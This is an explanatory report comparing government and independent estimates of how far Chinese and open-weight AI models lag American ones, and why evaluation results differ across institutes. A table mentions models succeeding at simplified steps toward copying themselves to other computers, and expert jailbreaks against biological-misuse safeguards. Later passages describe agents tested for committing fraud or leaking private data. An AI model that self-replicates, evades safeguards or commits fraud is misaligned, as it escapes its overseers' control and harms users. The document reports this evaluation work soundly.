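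The lag can be measured by matching individual models or by comparing trend lines. Matching V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, with GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, gives a lag of eight and a half months. Comparing the trend lines gives the time between the American trend reaching a certain score and the Chinese trend reaching it. If both trends rose by 50 points a month and the Chinese one was always 400 points lower, the lag would be eight months. CAISI says the American frontier does tend to lead by roughly that much.

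The lag is measured by matching V4 Pro to GPT-5, so it doesn't reflect any progress after GPT-5. GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro and scored 460 points higher. If it had scored 1,000 points higher, the American line would have changed, but V4 Pro would still have matched GPT-5 and the lag would still have been eight and a half months.

Chance variation in test scores has little effect on the lag. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier gained roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error would then change the lag by about two weeks.

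The matching rule can matter more, because a new model rarely has exactly the same score as an old one. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried three rules on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, using the ECI and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

| Rule | Lag on the ECI (months) | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index (months) |
|---|---|---|
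| Match with the next better American model | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Match with the next worse American model | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Distance between fitted lines | 6.1 | 2.9 |

The choice of index mattered even more than the choice of rule. The Artificial Analysis index puts more than half its weight on agent work and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong.

Epoch AI uses a more forgiving rule for open-weight models. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model unless the frontier model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. The average lag between January and May 2026 was four months under this rule, but six months if the open model had to score higher. Noisier tests make the lag look shorter under the forgiving rule, because fewer differences are significant.

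### How certain is the trend line?

The shaded area around each line in CAISI's July charts is a 95% *Working–Hotelling band*. It shows where the true trend could plausibly lie, if the trend is straight. CAISI explains that the data reject any straight line that leaves the band at any point. At time *t*, the band extends above and below the fitted line by:

*W* × *s* × √[1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)² / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²]

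- *n* is the number of frontier models.
- *s* is the typical distance of their scores from the line.
- *tᵢ* is the release date of each model, and *t̄* is the average of those dates.
- *W* is a multiplier that makes the band hold for the whole line at once. It depends on *n*.

Suppose a country has eight frontier models released at equal intervals over 16 months, their scores are typically 60 points off the line, and the line rises by 50 points a month. *W* is then about 3.2. In the middle, the band extends 68 points above and below the line, equivalent to about six weeks of progress. At either end, it extends 124 points, equivalent to two and a half months. An ordinary 95% interval for a single date would use a multiplier of 2.4 instead of 3.2 and be about a quarter narrower.

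The band is widest at the ends because a small error in the slope has its largest effect there. This is a problem for CAISI because the latest models, the ones people care about, are at one end. The Chinese line has its own band, so the distance between the lines depends on two uncertain estimates, but CAISI gives no interval for the eight months.

The band also applies to the trend, not to individual models, so a new model can fall outside it without contradicting the trend. It can't show whether a straight line is the right shape for the trend. If American progress sped up in spring 2026, a line fitted to all the models since o1 would understate the current rate.

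### The rival estimates

CAISI contrasted its eight-month estimate with DeepSeek's own results, which it read as putting V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, estimates a lag of about three to six months, only a few months less than CAISI's figure. It bases this on standard reasoning benchmarks, on which it says V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, and approached Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

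Some American commentators thought DeepSeek's figure was roughly right or too short. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the model felt further behind than that.

UK AISI's cybersecurity estimate, published in July 2026, put open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Both the four-month and seven-month figures come from GLM-5.2, while V4 Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in cybersecurity. V4 Pro's lag there was longer than the headline estimate suggests, although UK AISI treats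 results from simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

A later estimate is less favourable to open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October 2026 analysis that put GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind. Neither estimate seems to include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which UK AISI has since found comparable to Claude Mythos 5.

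The most useful outside evidence on the V4 Pro dispute is *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open model did. For example, DeepSeek R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. Open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but only four to six months behind on public ones.

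| Source | Comparison | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro, standard reasoning benchmarks | 3–6 |
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro, five domains | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, four domains (matches GPT-5.2) | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity (matches Opus 4.6) | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models, many benchmarks | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
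| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023, many benchmarks | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, public benchmarks | 4–6 |

### Why the estimates can all be honest

DeepSeek measured reasoning, UK AISI measured hacking and CAISI averaged five domains, so their estimates of the lag need not agree. The public benchmarks in the forum post give a lag almost the same as DeepSeek's estimate, and the private ones give a lag close to CAISI's. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from whether the tests are public or private.

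The usual explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily towards public benchmarks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones because they want to look close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to this alone. The longer lag might also come partly from the kind of task, since all three of the forum post's reasoning benchmarks are private. Evaluators of private tests also often run open models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoids this by running the models itself.

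The token limit set for a test can also affect the measured lag. Lyptus Research measured how long the cyber tasks that models could complete would take humans, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased this time from 3.1 to 10.5 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Testers who gave one model a higher limit than another could therefore create or erase a lag of this size. The effect is much smaller when models have the same limit. UK AISI's matches didn't change when it raised its limit.

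The estimates also use different reference models. CAISI's May chart compared publicly released models, while its July results included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of that model six weeks before its launch. If American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, the gap between the best models each side has built is wider than any of these estimates.

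The drop in CAISI's estimated lag from eight months in May to six in July is also weak evidence that China was catching up. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 had very similar results in the July table. If each domain counts equally and CTF-Archive-Diamond alone represents cybersecurity, V4 Pro averages 67% and GLM-5.2 averages 70%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. The change of benchmarks probably explains part of this difference. If the July scale also put V4 Pro near GPT-5.2, V4 Pro's lag would be about four and a half months.

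### What one figure hides

V4 Pro's lag depends heavily on the domain. The model was nearly level with the best American models in mathematics but 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, CAISI's private software benchmark. Nobody outside CAISI can turn the PortBench gap into months, because CAISI hasn't published PortBench scores for American models from 2025.

A large gap in points can also correspond to a short lag in time. V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. But a commenter on the forum post suggested that a score in this range would put it about five months behind the leading models of November 2025, and one of the post's authors agreed. American developers had gained 33 points on the puzzles in only a few months.

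This makes the match with GPT-5 harder to understand. The same discussion implies that no closed model had passed 20% on ARC-AGI-2 before November 2025, so GPT-5 would have been at least 26 points behind V4 Pro. GPT-5 also trailed on the OTIS-AIME mathematics contest, scoring 92% in CAISI's December results compared with V4 Pro's 97%. To match V4 Pro's five-domain average, GPT-5 would have needed a combined lead of at least 26 points in the other three domains. Opus 4.6, a newer and stronger model, had a combined lead of about 24 points in those domains.

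GPT-5's aggregate score therefore probably depends a lot on older benchmarks that may not have been run on V4 Pro. Item response theory allows models to be compared across different benchmarks, but the comparison is only as good as the links between the old benchmarks and the new ones. On the nine benchmarks in the May table alone, V4 Pro was probably less than eight months behind. CAISI could settle the question by adding GPT-5 to the table.

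### The case against CAISI's verdict

One objection is that DeepSeek can't inspect the tests that made its model look worst. CAISI named two of the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench, as held-out. Some press coverage wrongly named CTF-Archive-Diamond as one of the two, perhaps because CAISI grouped it with them in a chart of benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported. The July report describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as public.

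CAISI says it chose the suite before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, but neither step shows that PortBench's hidden tests are fair. A better check is to leave out both held-out benchmarks. With the four remaining domains weighted equally, GPT-5.5 averages 84%, Opus 4.6 averages 75% and V4 Pro averages 71%. The American models still lead, but V4 Pro's deficit to Opus 4.6 falls from eight points to four, so the held-out benchmarks probably lengthened the estimated lag. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate.

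Critics also have reason to be wary when a government evaluates its country's rivals using domains and weights it chose itself. But CAISI's results don't consistently favour American companies. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country.

There is little sign that CAISI skewed its measurements, though its overall figure for V4 Pro is higher than most estimates. In cybersecurity, where the government might have the strongest motive to report a large lead, CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind. That is at the low end of UK AISI's range, and on its narrow tasks UK AISI independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same American model as CAISI did. Outside government, Epoch AI also found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

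The charge of national bias is stronger against the officials who present the results. After CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick thanked President Trump for his AI policy and said DeepSeek's weaknesses showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). A capability lag doesn't measure security, so it can't support that claim about danger.

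News reports can exaggerate the results further. Tom's Hardware wrote that American models had won on all the tests and cost around 35% less. CAISI had reported a lead on almost every benchmark, and the saving applied to one American model. The article did point out that DeepSeek had released a newer model the same week.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. This is consistent with a lag of several months. If the leading models' scores have levelled off near the top of a test, a rival can narrow the gap from ten points to three and still reach every score eight months late.

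## Can results from different governments be compared?

Scores from two governments are rarely directly comparable, though conclusions about which model is stronger often are. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 on a scale that combines five domains, while UK AISI's main public report gives no overall score and doesn't name the models. Even when institutes run the same benchmark on the same model, small choices about prompts and settings can change the result by several percentage points, and in one Japanese test they changed it by almost 50 points.

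### A profile instead of a score

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It covers two years of tests on more than 30 models and keeps the domains separate. These are some of its main figures:

| Domain | What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
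| Cybersecurity | Success on tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Loss of control | Success on simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Safeguards | Time an expert needed to find a jailbreak that works on many biological misuse requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |
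| Effects on society | Share of people surveyed in the UK who had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | – | 33% |

The figures in this table can't sensibly be averaged, because they mix success rates, hours of work and survey results. CAISI can put its domains on one scale because it treats them all as tasks that a model has some chance of solving. UK AISI's profile is more useful to an official worried about one danger, such as biological weapons, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether one model is better than another. UK AISI says it didn't intend the report for that purpose. The models in the report are anonymous, so readers also can't look up how a model in CAISI's tables did in the British tests.

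Some of the figures are out of date. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level cyber task. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's hardest set of tasks, Digital Today reported.

### What a human baseline adds

A *human baseline* is the score that people get on the same test as a model. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 61% on a private biology test is impressive. AISI gave its biology questions to people with PhDs or similar professional experience, who averaged 38%.

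The best models scored up to 60% above the expert baseline of 38%. The 60% is relative, so the top score was about 61% (1.6 × 38%) rather than 98%, and a model with that score still missed about four marks in ten. It can't be a difference in percentage points, because models in 2022 were 40% below the experts, and a score 40 percentage points below 38% would be negative.

The choice of experts matters too. AISI's group could include someone with four years' experience in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory work. Biology is also so broad that a specialist in one part may do badly on questions about another. A team of specialists would therefore probably have scored well above 38%.

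Baselines from different countries can seem to contradict each other. AISI says that in mid-2024 a model first beat its experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But in December 2024 the American institute, now CAISI, found that OpenAI's o1 did worse than PhD-level experts on questions about laboratory protocols, including how to fix them (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). These findings can both be true because the tests were different. AISI used open-ended questions graded by language models, while the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test with its own group of experts. Whether a model is "better than a PhD" depends on the questions and the experts, so the phrase doesn't give two governments a common measure.

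The American testers made the models answer every question, but the experts skipped some. The testers scored each skipped question as a random guess, so one with four options earned the experts a quarter of a point. A different rule would have changed how far o1 was behind the experts.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

AISI also reports how long a task would take a human expert. In early 2023, the longest cyber tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts would have taken an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 the figure was over an hour, and AISI estimated that it was doubling at least every eight months.

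Hours are easier to understand than points on a scale, and evaluators can keep adding longer tasks as models improve. But AISI's hours are mostly experts' estimates, not measured times. In the o1 report, the British testers argued that it would hardly matter if an eight-hour task really took six or ten. That is reasonable for a general description of one model, but such differences matter more when comparing governments' results. If one government's experts tend to estimate six hours where another's estimate ten, the gap equals about six months of progress at a doubling time of eight months. Much of this error cancels out when a single institute compares models.

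The success rate has to match as well. The Trends Report uses tasks that models complete 50% of the time, while AISI's July 2026 analysis of token budgets used 80%, which gives shorter times for the same model.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. The American testers recorded how long the first human team took to solve each Cybench challenge in the original competition. One cryptography challenge took 42 minutes, and o1 solved it in all ten attempts. Another took 29 minutes, but o1 and the four other models tested with it never solved it.

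### Two institutes test o1

The o1 evaluation shows what happens when two governments test the same model at the same time with different tasks. Both institutes used simple ReAct agents and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each ran its own tests before the model's release:

| Domain | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench: below experts on four of five question sets | Not published |
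| Cybersecurity | Cybench, 40 challenges: 45%, against 35% for the best other model | 47 challenges: 79% against 90% at the easiest level, and 46% each at the next |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, nine machine-learning tasks: 48% against 49% | Software 50% against 67%, machine learning 2% each, general reasoning 57% against 58% |

In cybersecurity, both institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The report gives o1's score at the second level of the British tests as 46% in one place and 36% in another. The 46% figure is probably right, because it matches six of the 13 tasks at that level, while no whole number of tasks gives 36%.

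The cyber results differ on whether o1 was ahead. On Cybench, it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model did. In the British tests, it was roughly level with the best other models or slightly behind. The simplest explanation is that o1 was unusually good at cryptography puzzles, which the British tests didn't measure as a separate skill.

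Luck could also explain the American result. O1 solved four challenges that Anthropic's best model didn't, and Anthropic's model solved none that o1 didn't. If each of those four had been equally likely to be solved by either model, the same model would have solved all four about one time in eight.

The institutes agreed on more than the table suggests. Both found that o1 could handle easy cyber tasks but not the hardest ones, and neither found it clearly ahead in AI development. Their machine-learning scores of 48% and 2% can't be compared directly because they used different tasks and scoring rules. The American institute measured how far a model got from a starting solution (0%) to the best human result (100%). If the starting program was 60% accurate and the best human program 90%, a model that reached 75% would score 50%. The British institute counted a machine-learning task as solved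 only if the model reached 0.8 on the task's own scale, so it gave no credit for partial progress below that.

On the American scale, 100% is the best entry on a public leaderboard or, where there was no leaderboard, a perfect score, rather than a typical expert's result. A model that scores 48% might therefore be better than most people who tried the task.

The American institute's biology tests showed how much the format of a question can matter. The institute rewrote some of LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions about DNA and proteins so that models had to supply the answer themselves, and most scores fell. Some of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, and o1 might have picked the right number from a list of options.

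Neither institute still tests models in quite this way. CAISI has retired Cybench, limits most agent tasks by weighted tokens instead of a 100-message cap, and uses item response theory to combine its results. Its recent capability suites include neither LAB-Bench nor MLAgentBench. UK AISI has added simulated networks and larger budgets. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 with a shared set of tests, which avoids the main problem with the o1 comparison.

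For biology, the American institute had suggested *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. UK AISI has since found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group succeeded, 54% of the group with AI would succeed. This is better evidence of real danger than a quiz score, but another country could compare its result only if it recruited similar people and gave them similar tasks and time.

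### When laboratories run the same test

The best evidence on how much governments' laboratories differ is a small 2024 trial described in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teams' scores ranged from 89.9% to 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code, read each other's transcripts, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom.

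On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts:

| Institute | Prompt | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

All three scores came from the same model, so the model does not explain the gap of more than nine points. The American and British margins of error were 0.4 points or less because they measured only chance variation within each laboratory's set-up. A reader who saw these scores under three different model names would have been confident that the first model was much better.

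A second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). The third tested agents. In its cyber part, British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, another set of hacking challenges. They agreed on a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't give the three laboratories' scores side by side, so the exercise shows which settings affect the results but not how closely the laboratories' results agree when the settings match.

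Most of the changes mattered less than the testers expected. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect overall, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The token result probably doesn't apply to today's models, because the two models tested solved only about a tenth of Cybench, and UK AISI has since found tasks that stronger models solve only with far more tokens.

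Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, affected one model but not the other, though the report's detailed results and closing recommendations are inconsistent about which. Using the same temperature for both models might therefore have put one at a disadvantage.

Faults in the tests also affected the models unequally. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or failed connections in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task named a file `encrypt.txt` when the real file was `encrypt.py`, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Two laboratories that use the same faulty task can get similar scores that are both wrong.

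The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two language models graded the agents' behaviour alongside human reviewers. Their verdicts differed from the humans' in 15–41% of cases, depending on the language and the grader. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin they were stricter. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since followed up by jointly testing how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

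### The network's advice

According to the July 2026 guide from what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should always score answers in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to know. If they want to know what each model can do at its best, one fixed prompt may understate the ability of a model it doesn't suit.

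Adjusting prompts creates another risk, because an evaluator can keep trying prompts until one happens to work on the test questions. The guide therefore recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate parts: a few tasks for early experiments, about 70–80% for adjusting the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score.

This works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions. On one with 40 tasks, it would leave about ten for the final score. If a model solved half of those, the 95% confidence interval for its score would be roughly 19% to 81%. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb. For small benchmarks, it would be better to adjust the set-up on tasks from outside the benchmark.

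The guide also tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code and every setting. It recommends *preregistration*, which means agreeing on the method before collecting any data.

It covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out how to build new tests, how to interpret results, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, expert assessment and uplift studies. It also leaves out agent tests, apart from a note that much of its advice applies to them. Four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 table are agent tests, and so are AISI's simulated networks. The network therefore has no detailed common standard for the tests on which American and Chinese models differ most, and no agreed way to turn scores into claims such as "eight months behind".

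### The European Commission's part

The European Commission's AI Office was one of the three bodies that ran the cyber tests in the third exercise, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test), and reproducibility (somebody else can repeat the result).

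These standards describe what a good evaluation should achieve but don't specify tasks, budgets or a scoring rule, so two developers could meet them and still produce scores that can't be compared. If the Commission uses its new legal powers to test models itself, it will have to settle those details, and developers facing fines will have a strong reason to challenge its choices.

### GLM-5.3 in Japan and the United States

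In autumn 2026, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute both ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the closest thing to a natural test of whether results from different governments can be compared. CAISI published its result on 17 September and the Japanese institute on 30 October. GLM-5.3 earned an average of 8.34 of the 16 flags per task in Japan and about 9.8 in the United States.

CAISI took the best of three attempts, while Japan's institute made one, but this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Z.ai combined the flags from three runs, which can't give a lower score than taking the best run, and got only about 8.7. Unless CAISI was lucky, the prompts, the hosting or another part of the set-up must have differed too.

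The Japanese institute's first attempt shows how a small technical fault can ruin a comparison. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 flags because it rarely submitted its work, calling the scoring tool only 19 times across 41 tasks. 日本時事新聞 reported that the testers then sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, included that reasoning in the running record and explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. After these three changes, the model called the scoring tool 181 times. If the institute had published the first result, it would have seemed to contradict CAISI completely.

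Even the corrected comparison isn't entirely equal. The new settings raised GLM-5.2's average from 2.80 flags to 3.37. Opus 4.8's average is 5.22 in both of the institute's October reports, so the testers apparently didn't rerun it. The new settings may not have affected Opus 4.8's average, but the testers would have to rerun it to find out.

The broad conclusions agree much more closely than the scores. The Japanese institute and Z.ai both found that GLM-5.3 earned more than twice as many flags as GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. An official can rely on these findings to tell whether open-weight models have become much better at writing exploits, but not to enforce a legal limit of, say, nine flags, because the model would pass in one country and fail in the other.

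The institutes also have different uses for the results. Japan's institute proposes that companies combine them with other information to decide which software flaws to repair first, though it hasn't tested whether this works. A company would need to know which flaws the model exploited, which it can't learn from an average.

### What has to match, and what can stay secret

For two scores to be directly comparable, six things have to match or at least be known. Most of them can be public:

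| What has to match | What to publish | What may need to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The exact list and any changes | Held-out tasks, and those that would help an attacker |
| Scaffold | Code, prompts, tools and how earlier reasoning is passed back | Usually nothing |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, messages, time and attempts | Nothing |
| Grader | Scoring code, or the judge model and its instructions | Parts that reveal the answers |
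| Model version | Release, numerical precision, host, reasoning level and safeguards | Details of unreleased models |
| Statistical method | Results for each numbered task, and how they were averaged | Usually nothing |

A mismatch in any row can affect the comparison. AISI raised a model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by building a better scaffold. Error bars can also differ, because AISI averages each task's attempts before calculating standard errors, while CAISI seems to treat repeated attempts as separate tasks. The same results could therefore look more certain in an American report than in a British one.

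Governments have good reasons to keep some tasks secret. Published tasks end up in training data, and detailed tests of how to make a pathogen could help someone make one. UK AISI withholds its methods for high-risk tests for this reason. But protecting a task doesn't justify hiding the token limit or the number of attempts. It also doesn't explain why AISI's profile leaves out the models' names, though developers may be more willing to provide unreleased models if the institute doesn't rank them publicly.

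Governments can also compare conclusions without sharing any tasks, as long as they test some of the same named models. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its narrow tasks, which differed from CAISI's. Agreement between separate tests is in some ways stronger evidence than matching scores on a shared test, because the two institutes are less likely to have made the same mistake. Institutes could easily do this more often by each testing the same five or six models on their own private tasks and publishing the rankings.

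If the orders differ, somebody has to look at the tasks. Allied institutes could do that under a confidentiality agreement, or run each other's tasks on their own computers. This would help a British official decide whether to trust an American result, but it would do less to persuade DeepSeek or Z.ai, because China isn't a member of the network.
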